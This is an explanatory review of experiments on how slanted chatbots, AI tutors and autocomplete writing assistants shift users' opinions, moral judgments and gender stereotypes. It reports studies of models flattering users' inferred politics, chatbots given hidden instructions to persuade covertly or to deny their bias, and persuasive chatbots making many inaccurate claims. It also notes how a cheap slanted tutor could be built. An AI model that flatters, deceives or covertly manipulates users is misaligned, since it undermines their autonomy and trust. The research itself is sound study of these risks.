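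Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% expected this chatbot to drive people's choices further apart. Instead, it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. When the chatbot was instructed to support the user's leaning more strongly, the gap was about the same as without a chatbot. Sycophancy did work against convergence, as expected from the homework example, but other things in the first version's replies outweighed it. The most likely explanation is that the other 38% of the considerations included some that people hadn't thought of.

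It is unclear how far this applies to opinions, because most of the decisions concerned money or games and some had a correct answer. Participants had also seen each problem only minutes before, so they were more like a student starting an essay on an unfamiliar topic than an adult defending a long-held political view. An ordinary chatbot might therefore make students' opinions more alike on new subjects but leave them as far apart as before, or further apart, on subjects tied to their identity. The slight rise in spread in DeliberationBench is consistent with this, but it is too uncertain to be strong evidence.

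### How researchers measure a model's slant

Auditors usually give a model a political questionnaire and compare its answers with those of real voters. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested six models this way, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. On the 500 survey questions that divided Americans most, 70 to 77% of the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

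Törnberg and Schimmel then put a short introduction before each question. The share fell to between 14 and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85 and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. They think the models already treat an unidentified asker as someone who wants a liberal answer. When asked to describe that person, the models nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic, and 75% of the time they picked the Democratic option as the answer the person wanted to hear.

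Alternatively, the models may have treated the introduction as an instruction. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" can easily be read as a request to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel argue against this because the models that leaned furthest left also moved furthest right. But that would also happen if every model followed the instruction and gave conservative answers, since those that started further left would have to move further. They accept that some instruction-following probably contributed.

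Whichever reading is right, results from an audit that doesn't vary the asker's stated identity can be misleading about the answers that users with known politics will get. They may be a better guide to schoolwork, because on the 30 most divisive questions, an asker who claimed to be doing homework for a civics class got nearly the same answers as one who gave no identity. A student who doesn't mention politics may therefore get the liberal default, while one who has mentioned a conservative view may get something else.

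*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested whether chatbots match their answers to a user's politics, using 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their politics through small talk before asking a question. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT gave every kind of user an answer that matched their politics, while Grok did so only for conservatives. Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone, and Claude answered 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. On climate change and Nazism, most systems gave every user the same answer. The effect on a class could therefore depend on the chatbot and the subject, because answers that match each student's politics would tend to preserve disagreement, while giving everyone the same answer could reduce it.

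Questionnaires also miss framing, which distinguished the history summaries in Shu and colleagues' experiment. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for framing by making the same request about subjects on opposite sides of U.S. politics. For example, GPT-5.5 attacked Christianity's institutions and teachings at length when asked to criticize the religion, but when asked to criticize Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and instead criticized particular laws, movements and interpretations.

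The result depends heavily on what the auditor scores. The table shows two of Phan and colleagues' tests, where 100% means perfectly even treatment.

| Model | Equal willingness to help both sides | Similar framing of both sides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 41% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini helped both sides almost equally but framed them quite differently. The framing scores measure how uneven the treatment was, but not which side it favored. GPT-5.5 was also the judge, although the models ranked the same with other judges. The prompts asked for praise or criticism, so a student with a neutral question might see less of this difference in framing.

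Most audits test models through programming interfaces, while students use apps. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, used the consumer apps of Claude, Gemini and Mistral twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. Each time, the chatbots scored 40 actions of the last four U.S. administrations by their long-term effect on the country. All rated Obama's actions highest on average, followed by Biden's, then Trump's from his first term, then Trump's from his second. Two different chatbots disagreed about whether an action had been good or bad only about 4% of the time. Students who consulted different apps would have read similar verdicts, which makes convergence more plausible. The agreement doesn't show whether those verdicts are slanted or correct, because chatbots could share a bias as easily as an accurate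 reading of the evidence.

The apps also changed during the month with little or no notice. For example, Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral scores on five days in the week before its successor came out. Vasilyev also cites a study that found a small drift to the right in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude over 36 weeks. Karell and colleagues ran their experiments in spring 2024, so the liberal framing that both they and Shu's team tested may differ from what a student gets today.

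## Experiments in writing with an opinionated assistant

Autocomplete tools in email programs and word processors can suggest the next sentence while a student is still working out what to say in an essay. If most of the suggestions favor one side, they could change the essay, the student's opinion or both. To test this, researchers have given people a deliberately slanted writing assistant and then surveyed their opinions.

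### How the experiment works

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, introduced this design with 1,506 U.S. adults, aged 38 on average. It went as follows:

1. Participants saw a mock Reddit discussion asking whether social media is good for society, and had to reply in at least five sentences.
2. At random, they got no assistant, one that favored social media or one that criticized it.
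3. Whenever a participant with an assistant paused, the program sent the text so far to GPT-3, along with a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good (or bad). About 1.5 seconds into the pause, a continuation began to appear in grey.
4. The participant could accept the continuation word by word with the tab key, request another or keep typing.
5. A survey then asked whether, overall, social media is good for society. The researchers didn't put this question straight after the essay, so that fewer people would guess what they were studying.

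When people argued strongly for the other side, GPT-3 sometimes continued their argument despite the hidden instruction, so the researchers added a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Without such instructions, an autocomplete tool may mostly reinforce whatever a student has begun to argue.

Judges scored each sentence as 1 if it argued that social media is good, −1 if it argued that it is bad and 0 otherwise. Each assistant moved the average by about 0.29 points towards its own side (d = 0.5). In the survey, 45% of people who had used the favorable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19). Measured by d, the effect on essays was more than twice the effect on opinions, so a teacher who judged students' views from their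 essays would overestimate how much the assistant had changed those views.

Some participants probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. Posts written in less than 160 seconds differed most from those written without an assistant (0.38 points), but posts that took four to six minutes still differed by 0.20 points. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

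Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who seemed to share the assistant's view said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who seemed to disagree with it. These groups are approximate because the researchers asked about people's earlier views only after they had used the assistant, which had slightly shifted those answers too.

### Essays on standardized testing and the death penalty

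Jakesch and colleagues tested only one topic, and their participants might have changed their minds simply because they read new arguments. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (*Science Advances*). They ran two experiments with 2,582 online participants in total, and preregistered both by filing their plans in advance.

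*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, describes an experiment in which 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone, and some got suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favor testing. Others read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing without autocomplete. Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone for their opinion on testing, among questions on unrelated topics.

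People who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who had written alone, on a scale from 1 (no) through 3 (not sure) to 5 (yes), according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. That is as if nearly half of them had each moved one step toward it. The shift is more than twice the 0.2 points by which deliberately liberal history summaries moved readers in Shu and colleagues' experiment, though those researchers combined answers to several questions.

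The assistant also had a stronger effect than the fixed list, so its influence did not come only from the information in its arguments. However, people read the list once, before they started writing, whereas the suggestions appeared throughout the task and continued the writer's sentences. People may therefore have paid more attention to the suggestions, which could explain the stronger effect even if writing the essay did nothing further to change their minds.

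About 30% of participants who had the assistant accepted none of its suggested words, yet their opinions also shifted. Initial agreement with the assistant probably doesn't explain this. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accept none are likely to include many people who disagree with it.

The other experiment used GPT-4 and had 1,097 participants, who wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant's suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. For example, when someone writing about whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", the assistant suggested that it should be, because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks earlier.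 Those who wrote with the assistant had since moved towards its position, while those who wrote alone had not. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that the shift appeared across all the topics.

Roughly three quarters of those who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before the task and told others straight afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift, though the researchers had expected that it would. The study divided 1,097 people among several groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

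It isn't clear why the warnings failed, especially since a warning did weaken persuasion in an experiment with a conversational chatbot. They may have failed because a warning about bias doesn't supply the missing arguments. A writer who is on guard can still find the constitutional argument reasonable, because many people do make it. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help. A future experiment could test this habit by having half of the participants list their own arguments before the assistant appears.

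### Do people come to believe what they have written?

The researchers think that the assistant changes what people write, and that writing it changes what they believe. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify how the last step works, and mentioned three possible explanations. Take a student who has just written that standardized tests are fair:

- **Cognitive dissonance:** It is uncomfortable to have argued for something one doesn't believe, so the student adjusts the belief to fit the essay.
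- **Self-perception:** The student isn't sure what to think and infers an opinion from the essay, much as a reader would.
- **Biased scanning:** The student has just been thinking about arguments for testing, so these come to mind most easily when the survey asks.

All three could apply to someone who accepted no suggestions, if seeing them changed what the person wrote. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in interviews with 19 U.S. and UK adults who had written with a slanted assistant. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another argued against a suggestion, and so still wrote about a subject the assistant had raised. Many felt in full control because they could reject or edit anything, although they could only choose among the ideas they were shown.

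Bhat and colleagues also analyzed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. For each suggestion people saw on a subject, they wrote roughly two more words of their own on it. Part of this correlation must arise because the assistant continued whatever people were already writing about. But the assistant also changed what people wrote about, since assistants were randomly assigned and people given the critical one devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone.

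To test whether the writing then changes beliefs, researchers would need experiments that vary the writing itself. For example, they could have a second person read each finished essay. If readers' opinions shift as much as the writers' did, writing the essay has no effect beyond that of reading it.

Another experiment could borrow a method from older research on dissonance. In *Incidental mood state before dissonance induction affects attitude change*, participants who opposed a four-year bachelor's degree (1.9 on average on a scale from 0 to 9) wrote an essay in favor of it. To create dissonance, the experimenters let them accept or refuse the task. A similar experiment with autocomplete could let some people choose their side and order others to argue the assistant's. Dissonance and self-perception both predict a larger shift among those who chose, because people following orders have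 an excuse for what they wrote and learn little about themselves from it. If biased scanning is the cause, the choice should matter much less, but asking people to recall arguments for the other side before the survey should reduce the shift.

### Career plans for otherwise identical men and women

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) tested students, but they measured gender stereotypes in essays rather than opinions. The participants were 123 undergraduates in Bangladesh, 72% of them male, with an average age of 23. Each student read a short biography of a recent graduate and wrote a career plan for that person. Each of the four biographies had a male and a female version that differed only in the name and pronouns. Every biography described two experiences of leading or achieving something independently and two of helping or cooperating.

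The students worked in a supervised lab, either alone or with a chatbot based on Meta's Llama 3.3, which they had to prompt at least three times. For some, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to avoid stereotypes and suggest careers based only on skills, interests and experience. For others, the instruction was to treat men as natural leaders and women as naturally supportive, to suggest stereotypical jobs and to deny any bias if asked.

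A program then classified each sentence as agentic (about ambition, independence or achievement) or communal (about warmth and cooperation). The agentic gap is the average share of agentic sentences in plans for men minus the average share in plans for women. The researchers also counted a recommended job as matching the stereotype if more than 60% of U.S. workers in it were the same gender as the person in the biography.

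| Assistance | Students | Agentic share, men | Agentic share, women | Gap | Job matches stereotype |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 | 45% |
| Neutral chatbot | 41 | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 39% |
| Biased chatbot | 42 | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 | 71% |

The biased chatbot mainly affected plans for women, which contained much less agentic language than in the other groups. The evidence is strongest in the comparison with the neutral chatbot. The gap was 0.125 wider than among students who wrote alone, but that difference falls just short of conventional significance, with a standard error of about 0.073 (calculated from the reported test statistics). Two narrower comparisons with students who wrote alone were significant, one for the language used about women (p = 0.037) and one for stereotypical jobs (p = 0.024).

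Students with the neutral chatbot had a smaller gap than those without AI, so AI help doesn't inevitably add to stereotyping. But with only about 20 essays per version, this difference could easily be due to chance. Most of it came from less agentic language about men, not more agentic language about women. This chatbot had also been told to avoid stereotypes, so the result may not hold for chatbots without that instruction.

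Hossain and colleagues suggest that students can internalize stereotypes this way without knowing it. Their experiment can't show that, because they never asked the students what they believed about men and women.

None of the students reported anything unusual about the suggestions. They had little chance to notice the bias, because each wrote about only one person, and a stereotypical suggestion such as human resources is sensible for someone who tutors and organizes events. The bias is visible only across many essays, so a teacher reading them one at a time could easily miss it too.

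Other studies of gender bias in writing suggest that the assistant's slant and the writer's habits both matter. Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, had 231 students, most of them recruited online, write reviews of business plans in German. They found no measurable difference in gender bias between students who had AI suggestions and those who didn't. But nobody had instructed the models to be biased, and the suggestions showed no measurable bias either. Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, had 414 people write short stories, some of them with single-word suggestions. Suggestions that challenged stereotypes made stories that did so more common in some cases, but people overrode these suggestions more often than stereotypical ones, and stereotypical stories still outnumbered the others. Assistants may therefore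 strengthen stereotypes more easily than they weaken them.

### From these experiments to essays for school

The opinion experiments are strong evidence that a slanted assistant can shift a writer's opinions within a single session. The shift appeared with three models and six topics, and in one experiment the researchers could compare participants' opinions with their earlier answers. The two studies share several authors, so replication by other teams would be useful.

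In all the experiments that found a shift in opinion, the model was instructed to take a side. A student's usual assistant is unlikely to be as one-sided, and its latent bias may favour neutral positions. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among those who relied heavily on a model than among those who had no access to one, although nobody had asked for neutrality. The writers may have had firmer opinions than their essays expressed.

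Students may also have AI write whole paragraphs. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their views on political propositions and then received AI-written paragraphs expressing those views. The researchers asked them to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in minor ways. Some of the unedited paragraphs may already have been accurate. If belief change depends on working out an argument, a student who accepts a finished paragraph might be influenced less than one who writes sentence by sentence.

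How long the influence lasts is unknown. Williams-Ceci and colleagues surveyed people weeks before the writing task but not weeks after it, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was probably temporary. If opinions shift because some arguments are fresh in the writer's mind, the effect could fade within days. It might last longer if students adjust their opinions to fit the essay, particularly if they then defend it in class or revise it for a grade. Repeating the opinion survey a month later, without showing students their essays again, would give a first estimate of how long the shift lasts.

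## Experiments with chatbots told to change people's minds

The slanted writing assistants finished people's sentences. Other researchers have told a chatbot to argue for a position in conversation, then measured how much the person's opinion changed. AI tutors aren't normally told to do this, so these experiments indicate what a deliberately slanted tutor could do, not what tutors do now. Most of the experiments tested adults recruited through paid survey sites. The main exception is a small experiment with young adults at a university in Hong Kong.

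### Which methods make a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing and discussed the issue with a chatbot told to argue for a set position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants then rated the statement again, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

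In the last of the three experiments, the difference ranged from 8.6 to 11.8 points depending on the model. A conversation was also 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A student who discusses an issue with a slanted chatbot would therefore probably change their opinion more than one who only reads its summary.

The researchers varied how they trained and instructed the chatbots. The table shows roughly how many points each change added.

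| Change | Points added |
| --- | --- |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of several draft replies | 2.3 |
| Telling the chatbot to rely on facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Using a model trained with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
| Giving the chatbot information about the user | 0.4 |
| Training the model to imitate successful conversations | 0.3 (could be zero) |

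The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. The chatbot wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The 2.3-point gain in the table is for two freely available Llama models, and the gain was smaller for models that companies had already trained extensively. This method raised a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, making it roughly as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Someone could therefore build a slanted tutor without the resources of a large AI company.

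Giving the chatbots information about the user made little difference to how persuasive they were. They had at most the user's first rating, a written explanation of it and nine facts such as age and political party. An AI tutor that had worked with a pupil for a year would have much more information, so the result may not apply to it.

The researchers also compared eight persuasion strategies. Two strategies that psychologists have recommended, listening at length before arguing and appealing to the user's own moral values, did worse than telling the chatbot to be as persuasive as it could. The best strategy was to supply facts and evidence. People expect a good tutor to do the same, so a pupil would have little reason to suspect a slanted tutor that used this strategy.

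### Facts, whether or not they are true

Strategies that led the chatbots to make more factual claims were generally more persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a rise in persuasion of about 0.3 points. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The combinations of model and method that the researchers expected to be most persuasive moved opinions by 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

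The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but persuaded people no better. More likely, a chatbot gets more claims wrong when it has to produce a lot of them quickly. David Rand, a senior author of the study, warns in a release on AIhub that even arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

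A later study suggests that people rarely notice which claims are false. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had 6,923 adults discuss an issue by text without telling them whether their partner was a person or an AI. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

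The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. The AI replied almost instantly with messages of nearly 300 words. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' reply speed and message length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

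The AI's advantage over people was somewhat larger among participants who knew less about the issue (7.0 points versus 5.4), and students are often new to the subjects they study. But the human persuaders were typing to people they didn't know, whereas teachers know their students and speak to them face to face. The study therefore can't show that a slanted AI tutor would be more persuasive than a slanted teacher.

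### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

People might be harder to persuade about a choice they have already thought about, such as how to vote. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this before national elections in three countries. Participants talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversation moved them toward that candidate by about 4 points out of 100 in the United States and about 10 in Canada and Poland.

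The difference may be due to how much people already knew. By late 2024, most Americans probably had firm views of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris and had already heard most of the arguments about them. If this explanation is right, a slanted tutor would influence students more on topics that are new to them than on topics their families argue about at home.

The researchers also asked people how they would vote. In Canada, the share who said they would vote for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after they talked with a chatbot arguing for him. The rise was 2.5 points when the researchers told the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence. This fits the UK finding that persuasion depends heavily on factual claims, but the same instruction had no clear effect on votes for Poilievre's opponent, Mark Carney.

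Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2025). Their opinions still shifted, but that doesn't show how people would respond to a chatbot that hid its aim. People might be less guarded with such a chatbot, or they might pay less attention to it outside a paid study.

### Looking up an unfamiliar topic

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, studied a situation closer to homework. They recruited 299 U.S. adults, half Democrats and half Republicans, with an average age of 39. Participants had to use GPT-3.5 to learn about two obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Each participant's version had hidden liberal instructions, hidden conservative instructions or no instruction to take a side. In about 81% of first messages,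 participants just asked what the topic was, as a student might.

The slanted answers moved people in both parties. On topics that liberals usually support, the odds of a more conservative change were about four times as high with the conservative chatbot as with the neutral one. The liberal chatbot had no extra effect on these topics, because the neutral one also left both parties more liberal. Every participant used a chatbot, so it's unclear whether people who used the neutral one shifted because it had a slant it wasn't told to have or because they learned what the topic was.

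In another task, participants divided a city's spare money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans, then revised their plan after discussing it with the chatbot. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal one raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one, but they emphasized different considerations, such as equality or security.

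People who recognized the slant changed their opinions about as much as those who didn't. Only 54% of those with a slanted chatbot recognized it, and the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from doing so. The experiment also can't separate the effect of recognizing the slant from other differences between people who do and people who don't.

Fisher and colleagues report some evidence that knowing about AI protects people from a chatbot's slant, and suggest that education about AI could help. The evidence is weak, partly because participants judged their own knowledge and the only clear result was for Democrats discussing topics that conservatives usually support. The analysis also doesn't seem to test whether the slant moved knowledgeable people less. The researchers describe adding knowledge to their statistical model as a control variable, which shows whether knowledgeable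 people's opinions changed differently overall. To test for protection, they would need a term that combines knowledge with the type of chatbot. They say that the finding only suggests a hypothesis.

### Moral judgments of young adults in Hong Kong

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied people nearer to student age. The 53 young adults, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, had an average age of 22.8. More than half were at master's level, and none had majored in psychology.

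Each participant went through eight rounds in a private room. In each round, they read about a questionable act, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly or a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. They rated how immoral it was from 1 to 9 and how much punishment it deserved. Then they talked with a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies, and rated the act again. The chatbot was based on Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance.

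In four of the rounds, the chatbot discussed the act with hidden instructions to shift the participant's rating. If the first rating was above 5, it brought up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the person or harm that could be undone. If it was below 5, the chatbot brought up aggravating factors. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. In the other four rounds, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight acts again.

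| Ratings | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot talked about something else | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The people in the first row also appear in the other two, because each person rated several acts. The immediate shifts were statistically significant in both directions. Teng and colleagues report effect sizes of 1.58 for the stricter direction and 0.83 for the more lenient one. Calculated as an ordinary Cohen's d, the shifts are about 0.95 and 0.58. These are still large for a five-minute conversation, but the sample is too small to measure them precisely.

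Over the two weeks, the averages moved a little further in the intended direction, but neither change was statistically significant (p > 0.999 and p = 0.69), so the results don't support the researchers' claim that the effect grew stronger. At most, the results suggest that the effect didn't fade, and even that is uncertain because of how the chatbot chose its direction.

Suppose a student would usually rate some act at 6, but her rating varies between 4 and 8 with mood and attention. If she gives it an 8, the chatbot argues for leniency. Two weeks later, her rating will probably be closer to 6 whatever the chatbot told her, an effect called regression to the mean. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, where they would tend to move anyway.

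The ratings in the last row of the table barely changed, but such drift could still have occurred, because that row mixes acts that people first rated high with acts they first rated low, and the falls and rises would largely cancel out. The researchers' overall measure of persuasion has the same weakness. It counts any movement towards the middle as persuasion when the chatbot argued about the act, but rises and falls cancel out when the chatbot didn't.

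Teng and colleagues say they ruled out regression to the mean by splitting the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither set changed over the five minutes, but the ratings the chatbot had argued about did. This is decent evidence that the immediate shift was real, although people can easily remember a number they gave five minutes earlier.

The check works less well for the follow-up. By then, control ratings that had started above 5 had also fallen without any persuasion (p = 0.005). The researchers stress that the persuaded ratings held steady over the same two weeks. But if control ratings were falling during that time, the difference the chatbot had made was shrinking. Measuring what remained of it would require comparing the total change from the first rating to the follow-up in both sets, and Teng and colleagues don't report that comparison.

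In the control condition, participants didn't discuss the acts with anyone. Five minutes of thinking about a manager's possible reasons might soften a harsh rating even if the chatbot were neutral. Adding a chatbot told to discuss the act without pushing in either direction would help separate persuasion from reflection.

The results for punishment are also mixed. After the stricter conversations, people saw the act as worse but didn't want more punishment for it straight away, only two weeks later. The lenient conversations had no significant effect on punishment at either point. The researchers point out that the chatbot was told to change views on immorality, not punishment. Alternatively, people may have changed a number on a scale without changing their minds very deeply.

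Participants found the persuasive and chatty versions equally likable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence. This evidence is indirect, because a person can notice an attempt to persuade and still like the chatbot. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been more informative.

This experiment is still the closest to the case of a student whose tutor has a hidden moral agenda, and it suggests that such a tutor could influence the student immediately. It also shows how someone could deliberately make a class's opinions more alike, by having a chatbot argue every strict student towards leniency and every lenient one towards strictness.

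### Telling people about a bias

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that a warning about a conversational chatbot weakened its effect, unlike the less pointed warnings about a slanted writing assistant. They recruited 2,144 U.S. adults who agreed with at least one claim that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1, instructed to be persuasive but truthful, then had three exchanges to talk each person out of the claim.

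Some participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from material that favored the opposing party. For others, the researchers added facts about OpenAI head Sam Altman's political donations and statements, and a photo of him with a politician from that party. Another group read only that AI systems can be biased and aren't a definitive source.

| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the claim (on a scale from 0 to 4) |
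| --- | --- |
| None | 1.20 |
| ChatGPT's training favors the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, plus details and photo of Altman | 0.86 |

The strongest message cut persuasion by 28%, while the general warning had no detectable effect. The true reduction may be larger because the researchers selected people who agreed with a claim. Some of them would have moved away from it without any argument, and all three figures would include that drift.

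People who had read the strongest message wrote more and argued more. This may explain why the message worked even though Fisher and colleagues found no benefit from noticing a slant. Thinking that the chatbot belongs to the other side gives readers a reason to object to each argument, whereas merely suspecting a bias doesn't. The warnings for the writing assistant may also have failed because people can accept a suggestion without answering it.

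The warning made people more resistant to the chatbot without making them better at telling good arguments from bad ones. This isn't entirely reassuring for schools, because the chatbot was presenting the mainstream view in economics. A pupil who has heard that a tutor is biased toward the other political side might also resist its correct explanations.

### Getting people to listen

In most persuasion experiments, participants are paid to take part in the conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, studied what happens when they aren't. They first compared chatbots with videos in two experiments on a total of 10,417 people recruited online. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. It was about as persuasive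 as a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case (0.36 and 0.35 points on a five-point scale). In the other, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

The researchers then advertised a conversation with a chatbot through Meta, Facebook's parent company, and offered $1 for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, only 73 sent the chatbot two or more messages. A campaign that needs to reach millions of voters would struggle with a response rate below 1%.

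Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. The comparison assumes that the videos would be only 1% as effective in real life as in the experiment, while the chatbot would lose none of its effect. The experts they surveyed gave a median estimate of 14% for the videos, which would lower the videos' cost to about $7 per persuaded voter.

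A slanted tutor would have less trouble reaching people, because students already use chatbots for schoolwork and a school can require them to use a particular one. Attention could still be a problem, as it was with Khanmigo. A student who only wants an answer may skip the rest of the reply. The nine-minute political discussions in the UK study probably held people's attention better than many tutoring sessions would.

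### Chatbots that argue against the user

A persuasive chatbot can also bring opposing sides closer together. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (2026), Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues asked 527 U.S. adults to argue about issues such as postal voting. Some defended their own opinion, either in an essay or against a chatbot that took the other side. Others argued against their own opinion while the chatbot defended it. They did this twice, two weeks apart, on different issues.

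People who defended their own view against the chatbot moved further towards the other side than people who defended it in an essay (d = 0.43). They also reported understanding the other side's perspective better. The gap between how they felt about people who agreed with them and people who disagreed also shrank, but not clearly more than it did for the essay writers (p = 0.058).

Playing devil's advocate against the chatbot had no such advantage over writing an essay. People who tried it reported less understanding of the other side than those who wrote the essay alone. Teachers often use this exercise to make students consider other views, and the chatbot may have undermined it by supplying arguments for what the student already believed. A friendlier style of discussion reduced the problem somewhat.

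When Zhu and colleagues combined all the conditions, the chatbot conversations were no better than the essays at reducing hostility between political camps. Only 58 people wrote essays, split between the two tasks, so comparisons with them are imprecise. The results still suggest that the side a chatbot takes affects whether users' opinions converge. A chatbot that argues against each user would draw people on both sides towards the middle, unlike a sycophantic one.

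### How much of the shift remains later

Fisher and colleagues, DiGiuseppe and Robison, and many others measured opinions only immediately after the conversation. The table lists the studies that measured them again later.

| Study | Participants | Delay | Outcome | Share of the immediate effect remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teng and colleagues | Young adults recruited at a university | 14 to 16 days | Moral ratings | 118 to 134%, without allowing for drift |
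| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | UK adults | 1 month | Political opinions | 36 to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues | Adults recruited online | 5 weeks | Opinions on immigration policy | 57% |
| Lin and colleagues | Voters | More than a month | Political attitudes | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Adults recruited online | 5 to 10 months | Political opinions | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Adults recruited online | About 4.5 months | Donations to charity | None detectable |

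The figure for Lin and colleagues comes from an online summary of the paper. The other figures come from the papers themselves or from dividing the later effect by the immediate one.

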